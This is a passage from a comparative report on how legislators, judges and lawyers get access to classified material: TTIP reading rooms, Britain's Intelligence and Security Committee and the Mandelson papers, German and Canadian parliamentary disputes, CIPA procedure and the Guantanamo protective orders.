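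In July 2015, after leaks, the Commission briefly stopped sending member states reports on the talks and told officials to read them in Brussels. It complained that governments had put earlier papers into parliamentary databases where hundreds of people could open them, according to The Independent's *TTIP controversy*. Small countries worried that they could not spare people to read in Brussels. The US government had also opened reading rooms in its embassies for national officials. The one in Berlin offered places to 140 officials but admitted only one member of the German parliament, the Bundestag, according to the German news organisation Correctiv.

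Bundestag president Norbert Lammert warned that the Bundestag could not approve an agreement whose drafts it had been unable to check, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *EU Trade Commissioner Announces Reading Rooms For TTIP Text In EU Capitals* (2015). On December 2, 2015, after 11 months of negotiation with the Commission, the European Parliament announced that all 751 of its members could read the consolidated TTIP texts. Two days later, trade commissioner Cecilia Malmström promised reading rooms for national legislators in all 28 EU capitals. IISD's *European Commission gives in to pressures for increased transparency of TTIP texts* reports both decisions.

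National parliaments had leverage because they might have to ratify TTIP. Belgium also obtained access for its regional parliaments because they ratify treaties too, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *TTIP reading rooms in EU Member States*.

### The rules in Council document 14029/15

The Commission negotiated the conditions for the national rooms with the US government, and the member states approved them in December 2015. They appear in Council document 14029/15, the Council of the European Union's *Improving access of Member States to certain classified documents* (2015). Each government could choose the ministry and decide whether to show the texts on screen or on paper, but the other rules were common to all:

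- A security officer with a clearance controls the keys and stays in the room throughout each visit.
- Every reader receives an individual briefing, then signs a logbook that records the documents consulted and the times of arrival and departure.
- Phones and recording devices go into a locker outside. Any computer used for reading must have no network connection, printer or working USB port.
- Readers may take handwritten notes away, but the notes must not be so full that they amount to a copy.
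- Every document carries a watermark naming the member state.

Legislators had to be briefed and have a need to know, but they did not need a security clearance. The list of people who could see consolidated texts included Commission officials, central government officials and members of parliament, but not parliamentary aides or independent experts.

The US government agreed to the rooms only on a trial basis, and it could withdraw its consent for "any or all" of them if anyone disclosed a text or its contents. This was originator control applied to foreign legislatures. If a legislator in one capital disclosed a text, legislators in the other 27 could lose access too, which gave governments a reason to enforce the rules strictly. The arrangement also gave the United States a veto over what European legislators could read about an agreement they might have to ratify.

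### Two hours in Berlin

Germany opened its reading room in the economy ministry on January 28, 2016, and the first Bundestag member had an appointment the following Monday. The economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, would have preferred to put the room in the Bundestag. Correctiv reported that it had eight computer terminals and opened for two sessions a day, each two hours long. At 16 readers a day, the Bundestag's roughly 630 members would have needed about eight weeks to make one visit each.

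Katja Kipping, a member from the Left party and an opponent of the agreement, went on February 2. *What I didn't read in the TTIP reading room* describes how she locked away her jacket and bag, signed the rules and found a thermos of coffee beside a plate of biscuits. She estimated that the texts ran to about 300 pages, which left 24 seconds a page in a two-hour session. At two minutes a page, which is still quick for a legal text in a foreign language, she would have needed five sessions.

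The texts were available only in English. The ministry supplied dictionaries, but readers had no internet connection and so no translation software. Malmström had told German members that the Commission would translate the final draft but not the consolidated texts. Gabriel said the ministry would try to help any member who wanted a translator.

Legal meaning was a harder problem than language, and translation would not have solved it. Kipping could not use an example from the room, so she gave one from a leaked report. The US side had promised that the EU could still adopt "science-based" regulations. A trade lawyer might use that harmless-sounding phrase to attack much of the EU's food safety law, which the US government considers unscientific. Kipping could not bring a trade lawyer into the room, even one with a security clearance. Legislators in Washington could bring a cleared aide but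 had to leave their notes behind, while those in Berlin could keep their notes but had to read alone.

Members could not copy passages word for word, speak publicly about the contents or quote them in Bundestag debates. Kipping got round the ban by writing that she had seen nothing to support Gabriel's claim that TTIP would particularly help small and medium-sized businesses. This was clever but proves little, because she could not have read everything in two hours. Colleagues who disagreed could not quote the text in reply, because the same ban applied to them.

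### The Greenpeace leak

At the start of May 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of TTIP documents, including 13 of the 17 chapters that it believed the two sides had consolidated. In its *FAQ*, the organisation refuses to name its source and explains that it retyped the texts to remove spelling mistakes that might identify the original. Giving each copy its own errors lets an investigator match a leaked page to the copy it came from. Kipping had noticed "andd" and "teh" on her screen in Berlin and suspected that they were there for this purpose.

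The suspected markers did not prevent the leak, but they made it harder to verify. Greenpeace withheld the originals, so the public had to rely on a partnership of German news organisations that had compared them with existing documents. Commission officials disputed what the texts meant but did not claim they were forgeries.

Malmström called the reaction to the leak a "storm in a teacup". She wrote that a consolidated text shows what each side wants, not what either will accept (Agence Europe's *TTIP-Leaks* (2016)). The passages in brackets came from one side or the other, as Riegert (2016) also pointed out in *Just a misunderstanding?*. Most of the new information was about the United States. The EU's chief negotiator, Ignacio Garcia Bercero, told reporters that the EU positions were already well known but the American ones not necessarily, according to Statewatch (2016).

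The leak let outsiders compare the Commission's public descriptions with the drafts. On food safety, this gave the Commission supporting evidence that secrecy had denied it. *Much ado about nothing in TTIP leaks on food safety standards*, published on CAP Reform, a blog about EU farm policy, went through the chapter article by article and found that EU institutions and member states would still set their own food standards, as the Commission had said. It also described as intrusive a US proposal that would have made each national representative on an EU committee publicly explain a decision to reject or change a food safety measure. This analysis required reading the food safety chapter alongside the chapters on regulatory cooperation and disputes, which would have been very difficult in a two-hour session.

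The dispute over the precautionary principle, which lets regulators restrict a suspected hazard before the proof is complete, was less clear. Greenpeace complained that the leaked chapters never mentioned the principle. Bercero replied that the EU had included it in a proposal published that March, and Greenpeace (2016) answered that the proposal was not part of the consolidated text. Both statements can be true, since the leaked chapter on regulatory cooperation seemed to date from as early as mid-2015, before the EU made its new proposal (Alemanno, 2016, *What the TTIP Leaks Mean for the On–going Negotiations and Future Agreement?*).

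Greenpeace had a stronger case on lobbying. According to Greenpeace Netherlands (2016), the EU's recent public report on the talks contained one minor mention of industry input, while the leaked papers repeatedly referred to consulting industry. Malmström said the Commission treated submissions from trade unions and consumer groups the same way as those from industry. Even if it did, a reader of the public report would have underestimated how often the negotiators consulted industry.

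The leak was also a rough test of the argument for secrecy. Bercero said it was "not good for trust" between the two sides. Alemanno thought it had strengthened the EU's bargaining position, because it contained no proof that the EU was ready to give in to American demands. The talks continued after publication, with another round in July. Publication may still have made compromise harder, but the two sides never reached an agreement, so its effect remains unclear.

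### What the rooms changed

The rooms had little visible effect on votes. Congress approved fast track in June 2015, while the TPP draft was still restricted to the basement reading room. Some members turned against the legislation because of the secrecy, and Manchin gave his lack of input as a reason for opposing it. He was objecting to the restrictions, not to anything he had read. He told the Senate that he could not explain to West Virginia voters whether the TPP deserved support. Kipping wrote that nothing she read in Berlin had changed her earlier criticisms.

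President Trump withdrew the United States from the TPP in January 2017, and the TTIP talks had stopped by then. Neither agreement came to a final vote in Congress, the European Parliament or the Bundestag, so no one can tell whether members who had read the drafts would have voted differently from those who had not.

Readers may have had some influence in private. USTR's guidelines commit it to consulting the two trade committees on its proposals before showing them to other countries. Members of those committees could object while the wording could still change, and their staff could follow the text from one round to the next. An ordinary member with a single appointment was in a much weaker position. The rules let Brown, Manchin and Kipping publicly describe the room in detail, but not the clauses they had gone there to read.

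In August 2026 President Trump sent Congress a classified agreement on civil nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia. It would bring work to American companies and raised a dispute similar to those over the TPP and TTIP, though it was not the same kind of trade agreement. Boston 25 News' *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* reports that governments have normally published such agreements, sometimes with classified annexes. Officials had already signed this one, so secrecy could no longer protect negotiators still testing concessions, although Trump was still pressing Saudi Arabia to normalise relations with Israel.

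In September, 18 senators, including two Republicans, asked the administration to release the full text and two classified side letters (The Times of Israel's *US senators call for release of more information*). The agreement can take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it within 90 days of session. Opponents therefore have to persuade a majority of both chambers, but they cannot quote the text in public while it stays classified.

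## Secret material before parliaments in the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada

Legislators who read the trade drafts had no power to publish them. In Britain, Germany and Canada, disputes over secret papers have often been as much about who may publish them as about who may read them. All three countries have permanent committees that routinely handle intelligence material, but they have also tried other arrangements when a committee's rights did not go far enough or the opposition distrusted it. In Germany, a retired judge read a secret list for a parliamentary inquiry. In Canada, a few members of Parliament read secret files, and former judges decided how much to release.

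### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversees Britain's three intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and related units in several departments. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. Each House appoints its own members, but only from people the Prime Minister has nominated after consulting the Leader of the Opposition. Ministers may not serve. The members choose the chair, currently Lord Beamish, a former Labour MP. Members commit a crime under the Official Secrets Act 1989 if they disclose intelligence without authority, even if the disclosure does no damage.

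When the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) asks an agency for information, the agency's head must provide it unless a minister decides to withhold it, and must tell the committee of any such decision. A schedule to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* gives the minister two grounds for withholding information. One is that the information falls into a defined category of sensitive material and national security requires keeping it from the committee. The other is that the minister would properly refuse the same information to an ordinary select committee of the Commons, for reasons that need not involve national security. This second ground is broad because select committees usually take evidence in public and the ISC does not.

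The committee has weaker rights to examine particular operations. It can examine one if the Prime Minister asks it to, or if it and the Prime Minister agree that the matter is of significant national interest and not part of an ongoing operation. Otherwise it can use only the information that the agencies and departments volunteer.

The agencies also review the committee's reports before publication. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), the process starts with a fact check, after which the agencies may request cuts on the Prime Minister's behalf. The committee requires them to show how publication would cause harm. If it rejects a request and the agency still expects serious damage, the agency's head must argue the case in person. The Prime Minister makes the final decision and, after consulting the committee, can require it to remove anything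 prejudicial to the agencies' work. Three asterisks mark each cut in the published report.

The checks take a long time. The committee finished a report on Iran in November 2023, and the checks were still going on in March 2025. The delay was partly because the committee's members lose their posts when Parliament dissolves for an election, and after the dissolution of May 2024 Britain had no ISC until December 16.

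### A watchdog on the Cabinet Office payroll

The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, employs the staff of the Intelligence and Security Committee. In 2013 the committee took on oversight of two intelligence units inside that department, and both sides agreed that the committee's staff should move out, but they never did. The government promised safeguards in the meantime, which the committee says officials have "completely ignored in recent years".

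The 2013 settlement gave the committee the equivalent of 15.1 full-time staff and £1.84 million a year. For 2024–25 the Cabinet Office allowed it nine staff and £1.425 million. Over the same period the two Cabinet Office units it oversees grew from about 150 people to about 350. The committee reported that the shortage of staff, the interference and its outdated remit had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions.

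A deputy prime minister had agreed to 15 extra posts shortly before the 2024 election, but officials did not act on the agreement. The committee then made its complaint public, as *Security watchdogs take aim at Cabinet Office* (Dunton, 2025) reported. Written confirmation of the posts arrived within two weeks, on May 13, 2025.

In April 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the extra money and staff that the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) wanted, and was reviewing the memorandum that lists which parts of government the committee may examine (Jarvis (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*). The ISC also wants a legally separate office, which would probably require a change to the 2013 Act. The committee's *Press Notice* (2026) of March 11 still gave a Cabinet Office e-mail address for its press officer.

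### The Mandelson papers

On February 4, 2026, the House of Commons passed a Humble Address, a motion asking the monarch for government papers. By convention, governments treat such motions as binding. This one requested papers about Peter Mandelson, whom the government had appointed ambassador to the United States and later dismissed over his friendship with Jeffrey Epstein. It gave the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) the unusual job of reviewing any papers whose publication might harm national security or international relations.

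The ISC's *Press Notice* (2026) of February 10 sets out a sequence in which officials would first agree with the police on how to protect a criminal investigation, then decide which papers the motion covered, then pick out those they thought too sensitive to publish. The ISC would see only that last group. It did not ask to search the government's files, and it told officials that deciding what the motion covered was the government's job alone, so it had no way of knowing whether they had left something out.

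The committee did insist on making the final decision about the papers it received. After a meeting on February 26, officials confirmed in writing that neither the Prime Minister nor anyone else in government could overrule a committee decision to publish, according to a further *Press Notice* (2026). The committee thus had more authority over the government's papers than it has over its own reports. It first used that authority on March 5, when it considered one document and agreed with the redaction the government had proposed.

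Paul reported in *Redactions to Mandelson files ‘too broad’, says watchdog* that the ISC had ruled on 337 documents by May 15. By then the dispute had moved to redactions that the ISC had no power to review. The government was also removing junior officials' names, contact details and other people's personal data. The committee said the motion allowed redaction only for national security and international relations, and argued that ministers who wanted other exceptions should ask the House for them.

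Darren Jones, the minister responsible, replied that earlier governments had made similar cuts and that an independent senior barrister had checked the process. The public would probably gain little from seeing a junior official's telephone number. But a member of the ISC told the Commons that the House had no way to check whether the cuts went further than necessary. He added that ministers also planned to withhold material to protect commercial confidentiality and the monarch, and to withhold some vetting documents entirely (Hansard's *Lord Mandelson* (2026)).

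The vetting documents mattered because the government's vetting agency had recommended against clearing Mandelson, and the Foreign Office had cleared him anyway. Sir Julian Lewis, a former chair of the ISC, argued that showing the committee the raw file could not undermine vetting, because the committee had not leaked in more than 30 years (Lewis (2026), in *Cabinet Office*). Ministers gave the committee the summary and the recommendation but not the answers people had given to the vetting officers. Jones (2026), in *Closing Statement on the Humble Address*, said that people would stop answering frankly if the government published such material, and quoted Beamish as agreeing that the committee should not receive it.

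Jones's argument was about publication, and Lewis had asked for something narrower. Still, people may be less willing to tell a vetting officer about a friend's debts or affairs if nine politicians will read the answer, however discreet they are. The summary probably gave the committee the fact it most needed, that the Foreign Office had disregarded the advice.

The government published its second and much larger batch of papers on June 1, except for documents the police wanted withheld. On November 5 the Cabinet Office's top official, Catherine Little, wrote to Beamish that the police had cleared some of these, and that her staff would refer any that might need security redactions to the ISC (Little (2026)). More papers came out on November 26. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, said the same day that officials had seemed well aware of the risks from Mandelson's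 business interests, and asked which meetings they had kept him out of (Foreign Affairs Committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026)). Her committee could not have used the papers if they had stayed with the ISC.

### Germany's control panel and secret registry

Germany's Parliamentary Control Panel has its legal basis in Article 45d of the constitution and the 2009 Control Panel Act. The Bundestag elects the panel from its own members, so the head of government, unlike the British Prime Minister, has no power to nominate them. Each candidate needs the votes of a majority of all Bundestag members, so a majority can keep opponents out. In June 2025, the candidates of the far-right AfD and the Left party both failed to win enough votes.

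In Germany, the government must keep the Bundestag's intelligence oversight panel informed about the three federal intelligence services. The panel can also demand files, question staff and enter the services' premises. The government may refuse for compelling reasons, such as protecting a source, the privacy of third parties or its own internal deliberations, but it must give the panel its reasons. If two-thirds of the panel's members disagree with a refusal, they can take it to the Federal Constitutional Court. The panel writes its own reports to the Bundestag, but its members must keep its proceedings secret and may comment publicly on a particular case only after a two-thirds vote.

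Intelligence staff may take a complaint about misconduct at work to the panel without telling their superiors first, and the Act forbids their employer from punishing them for it. American intelligence staff must wait for the Director of National Intelligence to explain how to approach Congress with such a complaint.

Other Bundestag members read classified papers in the secret registry, the *Geheimschutzstelle*, which stores them and supervises the reading. The registry belongs to the Bundestag, whereas the room for the TTIP drafts was in a ministry. Members need no clearance, though their aides do. The government often deposits secret answers to members' written questions there. The member who asked can read the answer but cannot use it in a speech.

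### One judge and a list of search terms

The panel's rights cover only information that the German services have the authority to share. Material from a foreign partner may fall outside them. The Bundestag faced a similar limit in 2015, when a different committee wanted to see an American list.

The Bundestag set up a committee of inquiry in 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by America's NSA. The committee learned that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had been searching the communications it intercepted for terms supplied by the NSA. These terms, known as selectors, were mostly telephone numbers and e-mail addresses. The BND had rejected about 40,000 of them, some because they targeted European governments or companies. The committee asked for the list of rejected terms, which would show whom the NSA had tried to spy on with German help.

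The government refused because the United States had not consented. In July 2015 it appointed Kurt Graulich, a retired judge of the Federal Administrative Court, to read the list and report to the committee. The governing parties, which had a majority on the committee, accepted this, but the Greens and the Left wanted to read the list themselves and objected that the government under investigation was choosing the investigator.

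Graulich delivered his report that October, in a public version and a longer classified one. He found that the NSA had broken its agreement with Germany by supplying terms aimed at European government bodies, and he criticised the BND for failing to catch them sooner. He was clearly not just speaking for the government, but the committee could not check how he had sorted the terms. If its members suspected that he had put a company in the wrong category, they could only ask him about it, because they could not see the terms themselves.

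The opposition sued. On October 13, 2016, the Constitutional Court ruled that a committee of inquiry's right to evidence extended in principle to the list, and it did not treat Graulich's report as a substitute. It still ruled for the government, reasoning that breaking Germany's promise of confidentiality to the United States could damage intelligence cooperation and with it the government's ability to protect the country. The court gave this more weight than the committee's interest in the individual terms, particularly since the committee had already learned a good deal about the practice from other evidence.

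The ruling concerned a foreign government's secrets, so it does not entitle a ministry to keep its own files closed by offering a reader it has chosen. But it did let an outside party's refusal override a constitutional right to evidence. A holder therefore has a better chance of keeping its most awkward records from parliament if it stores them jointly with a foreign partner.

### Canada's judges as arbiters

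Canada's House of Commons has twice forced a government to let someone else decide on its redactions. On December 10, 2009, it ordered the government to produce uncensored documents about prisoners whom Canadian troops had handed over to the Afghan authorities. Some of the prisoners said they were then tortured. Stephen Harper's minority Conservative government refused, citing national security. On April 27, 2010, the Speaker, Peter Milliken, ruled that the House had the right to order any document it needed, and he gave the parties two weeks to find a way to read the papers safely.

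The Conservatives, the Liberals and the Bloc Québécois signed an agreement that June. It divided the work in two:

- One member from each party, sworn to secrecy, would read the documents with and without redactions and decide which passages the House needed in order to hold the government to account.
- Three former judges would then decide how to make that information public, for example by lifting a redaction or writing a summary. Neither the government nor the members could appeal.

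The New Democratic Party (NDP) refused to sign, mainly because the government could still keep legal advice and cabinet papers out of the process.

The arrangement was fair but very slow. After a year, the readers had reviewed some 40,000 pages, and the government published about 4,000. The review had cost roughly 12 million Canadian dollars, or 3,000 dollars per published page. The Conservatives, who had by then won a majority, closed the review, and the opposition parties no longer had the votes to keep it going.

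The second case concerned two scientists whom the government had dismissed from the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg over their dealings with China. In June 2021 the Commons ordered the Public Health Agency to hand over its files. The agency's president declined, and the Speaker summoned him to the chamber for a formal reprimand. The government then asked a court to block the order, but dropped the case when an election was called. In late 2022 the parties agreed to use the Afghan model again, this time with the NDP taking part.

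The four members and three former judges spent more than a year reviewing a few hundred pages, which the government published on February 28, 2024, nearly three years after the House's order. The members, who could compare the redacted and unredacted versions, wrote that most of the redacted information seemed to protect the agency from embarrassment and had little to do with national security. The judges' agreement to lift most of the redactions made this criticism hard to dismiss as party politics.

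### The standing committee that opposition parties distrusted

The government had first offered to send the Winnipeg files to the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), which Parliament created by statute in 2017. The opposition rejected the offer because NSICOP, although it consists of members of both chambers, is formally part of the executive and not a committee of Parliament.

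The Prime Minister in effect chooses NSICOP's members, after consulting other party leaders. They obtain Top Secret clearances and swear an oath. Unlike members of the US Congress, they cannot rely on parliamentary privilege if they reveal a secret in debate. They may demand anything a department holds except cabinet papers and a few other protected categories, such as the identities of confidential sources. A minister may also withhold certain operational information if disclosing it would injure national security, but must give reasons. The committee sends its reports to the Prime Minister, who can order cuts before Parliament sees them.

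In June 2024 the Canadian government published a redacted NSICOP report on foreign interference. According to the report, some members of Parliament had helped foreign states, knowingly or half-knowingly. It gave no names, and an uproar followed. The government offered to let party leaders with a security clearance read the full text.

Elizabeth May of the Green Party read the report and told reporters she was relieved because she had found no list of disloyal colleagues. Jagmeet Singh of the NDP read the same text and was more alarmed than before. He said some members had knowingly worked against their own country. The public could not tell which of them had understood the report better.

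Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, declined to apply for a security clearance. He said that once he had read the secrets, he could no longer speak freely about foreign interference or criticise the government's handling of it. Tom Mulcair, a former leader of the NDP, agreed with him. The same worry kept some American representatives from reading the classified parts of an intelligence bill.

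Poilievre's critics replied that secrecy rules cover specific information, not the whole subject. May and Singh had both held press conferences about the report. A leader who knew which of his members a foreign state was courting could also act without saying why, by leaving someone off a committee or refusing to approve a candidate. In October 2024 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau told a public inquiry under oath that he knew the names of Conservatives involved in foreign interference or vulnerable to it, and that Poilievre could not protect his party because he refused to hear them. Under questioning, Trudeau conceded that there were Liberal names too. Poilievre challenged him to publish the names and said that his own chief of staff had received classified briefings without hearing of any such Conservative.

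The critics were right that a cleared leader can still talk about foreign interference, but Poilievre had a point that clearance makes it harder to attack the government. A politician who reads in secret that an official ignored a warning, and later sees half the story in a newspaper, has to remember where he learned each detail before he speaks, while rivals who haven't read the secret material can simply repeat the newspaper. However, a party leader is also the person best placed to act on a warning about his own members, and Poilievre gave up the chance to do so.

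The inquiry's commissioner, Justice Marie-Josée Hogue, reported in January 2025 that she had found no evidence of traitors in Parliament conspiring with foreign states. Her finding was much closer to May's reading than to Singh's. She also recommended that party leaders get Top Secret clearances. Around the same time, Poilievre turned down a narrower briefing from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service that did not require such a clearance. His office said he could have discussed it only with a lawyer and acted on it only as the government allowed. He maintained his refusal through the spring 2025 election campaign.

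### Committee, single reader or arbiters

A standing committee is the best of these models for routine work because its members learn how the agencies operate and it can start on a new question the same week. But in Britain and Canada, the head of government influences who sits on the committee and what it may publish. The ISC's history also shows that a government can weaken a committee by leaving it short of staff, even without refusing it any documents.

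A single reader is quicker than a group, and a holder worried about disclosure will accept one more easily. Graulich, a judge, needed about four months, and the foreign government that would not let eight legislators see its list did not prevent him from reading it. But everyone else has to take his word. The German government could have reduced that problem by letting the opposition choose a second reader or letting the committee pick entries at random for Graulich to explain.

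The Canadian system of arbiters suits a dispute in which the overseer suspects that the holder is citing security to hide embarrassing material. Legislators make the political judgment about what matters, and people with no stake in the outcome decide what is safe to release. The ISC played the arbiters' role in the Mandelson case, but legislators there did not see all the other redactions, as their Canadian counterparts did.

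Governments do not readily agree to arbiters. Both Canadian panels came about when the governing party lacked a majority and had already lost a vote on the papers. An overseer who wants an arbiter when the holder of the evidence is in a stronger position would need the law to provide for one before the dispute begins.

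## Classified evidence in US criminal trials and Guantanamo cases

Trial judges settle disputes over secret evidence in US criminal cases. The *Classified Information Procedures Act* (CIPA, 1980) sets out how federal judges decide which classified information a defendant may see and use, and how they penalise the government if it still refuses to release that information. CIPA does not cover prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, the US naval base in Cuba, who challenge their detention in civil cases. In those cases, judges in Washington borrowed from criminal procedure and ordered the government to provide a reading room for the prisoners' lawyers.

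### Graymail

A criminal defendant has a constitutional right to evidence in the government's possession that could help clear him. A defendant who once worked for an intelligence agency can abuse that right by demanding secrets barely connected with the charge, or he can threaten to reveal secrets in court, hoping that prosecutors will drop the case to protect the information. Lawyers call this graymail, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024). An honest defendant can put the government in the same position. For example, a former official accused of leaking one report might need several other secret reports to prove that he had permission.

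The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) moves disputes over classified evidence to closed hearings, before the trial where possible. Otherwise prosecutors might not learn which secret the defence wanted to use until a witness was already answering questions about it. Courts have held that CIPA only sets procedures and gives neither side a new privilege.

### From indictment to hearing

After an indictment, either side can ask for a conference at which the judge sets a timetable for handling the classified material. Prosecutors cannot use an admission made there against the defendant unless he and his lawyer both sign it, so the lawyers can talk fairly freely.

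If the government asks for a protective order, the judge must issue one. The order usually lets only people with a security clearance read the classified information that prosecutors give the defence. When a defence lawyer has failed to get a clearance, courts have appointed another lawyer who has one. Judges and jurors don't need a clearance. Defendants usually don't either, but some courts have required one where the material was especially dangerous. A defendant who could not get a clearance was not allowed to see that evidence, and his lawyer could read it but not discuss it with him.

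The judge also appoints a classified information security officer, often called the court security officer, who helps lawyers and court staff get clearances and handle documents properly. These officers come from the Litigation Security Group, a small office in the Justice Department's management division, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Keeping Government Secrets*. They work for the same department as the prosecutors, but in a separate office.

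Prosecutors normally have to hand over evidence that could help the defence. Under section 4 of the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA), they can ask the judge to let them delete classified passages, provide a summary instead, or admit the facts the passages would tend to prove. The judge may let them make the request in a statement that only the judge reads. If the judge grants the request, the court seals the statement and keeps it for a possible appeal. In federal courts in Washington, D.C., a defendant is entitled to classified information only if it is at least helpful to the defence, a stricter test than relevance.

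Section 5 of the Classified Information Procedures Act requires a defendant who expects to reveal classified information to notify the prosecutor and the court in writing by the judge's deadline, or within 30 days before trial if there is none. Courts require the notice to be specific. Without proper notice, the judge can exclude the information and stop the defendant from questioning witnesses about it.

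The government may then ask for a hearing under section 6. The judge must close it if the Attorney General certifies that a public hearing could expose classified information. The judge decides whether the defendant may use each item and gives written reasons. Defence lawyers take part, but the government may describe items it has never shown them by general category alone. Because the defendant has had to reveal part of his case early, the government must normally disclose the evidence it will use to rebut any item the judge allows.

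### A cable and its substitute

If the government loses at the hearing, it can still offer a summary of the secret document or an admission of the relevant facts in its place. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the document would. Courts do not require an exact equivalent, but the wording must be neutral.

Suppose prosecutors charge an exporter with knowingly shipping restricted electronics abroad without permission. He says an American official told him beforehand that the US government had approved the sale. In a secret cable, an undercover intelligence officer reports giving him that assurance on March 3, nine days before the shipment, in front of a foreign informant. The exporter's lawyer has a clearance and has read the cable. The government proposes a summary of it, and the judge considers whether a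 fuller admission would be fair.

| Detail | Secret cable | Proposed summary | Fuller admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 3 | "That spring" | March 3, nine days before the shipment |
| Speaker | Named undercover officer | "A government employee" | A US official responsible for contact with the exporter |
| Message | Washington had approved the sale | They "discussed his business" | Washington had approved the sale |
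| Informant | Named | Left out | Left out |

The judge can check whether the lawyer could make the same arguments with the substitute as with the cable. The proposed summary fails this test because "that spring" might mean after the shipment, a "government employee" might be a receptionist, and the assurance is missing. The admission keeps everything that bears on what the exporter believed, without naming the officer or the informant. It may help him more than the cable would, because prosecutors can no longer argue that the cable is wrong.

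The informant's name could still matter if prosecutors argue that the exporter never believed the assurance, because the informant is the only other person who saw the exporter's reaction. The judge would then have to decide whether the defence needs the informant as a witness.

If prosecutors had used section 4 instead, the judge might have approved the summary without hearing from the exporter's lawyer. A judge who did not know the exporter's defence could easily miss the importance of the date. The judge could reduce that risk by first asking the lawyer to explain the defence privately.

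### When the government still refuses

If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still block disclosure by filing a sworn objection. The judge must then forbid the defendant to reveal the information, but must also dismiss the indictment unless dismissal would not serve the interests of justice. In that case the judge orders a lesser remedy, such as:

- dismissing only some of the charges;
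- deciding against the government the issue to which the secret relates;
- excluding all or part of a witness's testimony.

Excluding testimony would not help the exporter much, because he needs the officer's words in evidence. A finding that an official had told him the sale was approved would probably end the case.

The penalty takes effect only after the government has had a chance to appeal and then to withdraw its objection, so the government knows what penalty secrecy would bring before it makes a final choice. Before trial, it has 14 days to appeal, and the trial cannot start until the appeals court has ruled. If the dispute arises during the trial, the appeals court must hear the appeal within four days and decide it within another four.

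At trial, the judge can admit only part of a document, unless fairness requires the whole. The document can stay classified even after the jury has seen it. If a question might lead a witness to reveal classified information, the government can object, and the judge can ask each side what it expects the witness to say.

### The secure facility near Washington

In June 2008, the Supreme Court ruled that Guantanamo prisoners had a constitutional right to habeas corpus, a procedure in which a judge decides whether a person's detention is lawful. More than 100 of their cases were pending in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, and much of the evidence was classified. That September, Judge Thomas Hogan issued a protective order for those cases in *In re Guantanamo Bay Detainee Litigation* (2008).

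The order required the government to provide and pay for a secure area with the office equipment the prisoners' lawyers needed. Lawyers, interpreters, paralegals and investigators could work there once they had clearances and had signed a memorandum promising never to reveal what they read. They could take notes and draft court papers on approved equipment, but classified material had to stay inside unless a security officer authorised its removal. Lawyers in different cases could generally share classified information with one another. Their working conditions were much better than those of legislators in the trade reading rooms.

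The security officers could not reveal the lawyers' conversations or which documents they were reading, except to report violations or do their duties under the order. The Justice Department employed these officers, as it did the staff who logged Representative Jayapal's searches. But the prisoners' lawyers could rely on a court order, and anyone who broke it could face contempt proceedings.

Lawyers for Guantanamo prisoners had to treat everything their clients told them as classified until someone decided otherwise. After a meeting at Guantanamo, they handed over their notes, which staff sealed in front of them and sent on as classified mail. A lawyer who wanted to use the information publicly wrote it up in a memorandum and submitted it to the privilege team. The team consisted of Defense Department lawyers and intelligence or law enforcement staff who had not taken part in that prisoner's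 legal proceedings and could not do so later.

The team had seven business days to decide how to classify a memorandum in English, 14 if it contained another language, and 20 if they suspected a code. They could not share the contents with interrogators or opposing lawyers without permission, but they had to report certain threats, such as imminent violence, to the base commander. Keeping the review separate from interrogators and opposing lawyers was valuable despite the inconvenient delays. Senate investigators had no similar protection in 2009, when the CIA asked to review their notes.

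The system was still in use in January 2025, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued an updated order in *Al-Tamir v. Biden* for cases involving Top Secret and compartmented information. These are habeas cases, not prosecutions, so CIPA's penalties do not apply. Notes and legal mail now travel from Guantanamo to the secure facility "in the Washington, D.C., area" by courier or secure electronic transfer, and reviewers handle them as Secret until they decide otherwise. The review deadlines have not changed.

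The 2025 order presumes that a lawyer needs to know everything the government has about her client. The government can overcome that presumption by showing highly sensitive information to the judge alone, but it must normally notify the lawyer the same day. The rule for sharing classified information with colleagues in related cases is tighter than in 2008. Lawyers need an official's permission each time, though they can ask the judge to intervene if officials refuse unreasonably.

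### What lawyers could not tell their clients

Under both orders, a lawyer may not tell a prisoner at Guantanamo any classified information that he did not provide himself, including an accusation she has read in the secure facility. She can ask the privilege team to forward a request to the agency that classified the information, but neither order sets a deadline for that agency.

The orders also bar lawyers from discussing military operations, current political events, security at the base or the status of other prisoners unless the subject is directly related to the case.

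The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted a dispute between the parties over whether a lawyer could show a prisoner statements he had made to anyone other than his lawyers. In January 2009, the court interpreted the order to let one prisoner see statements he had made to US personnel.

### The appeal rulings on access

Lawyers with clearances did not see everything the judge saw. In 2004 the government removed from their copies of the evidence any details about other people or that could identify especially sensitive sources. It certified that the removed passages did not support a finding that the prisoner was not an "enemy combatant", the category of person it claimed a right to detain.

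The D.C. Circuit rejected that certification in *Al Odah v. United States* (2009). The judge had the full text and so had to decide whether the passages mattered. Information about a source could show that he was biased, had been coerced, or was elsewhere at the time. A list of other men at a training camp could identify witnesses who would say the prisoner had never been there.

The Justice Department first argued that the missing passages did not help the prisoners. After the hearing, it argued instead that lists of other people's names did not count as evidence against the prisoners. The court answered that information could matter in either case.

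The ruling also made access harder to obtain. The lower court had ordered disclosure because the passages were relevant, and the appeals court sent the order back for a stricter test. As *Paracha v. Bush* summarises it, a judge must find that:

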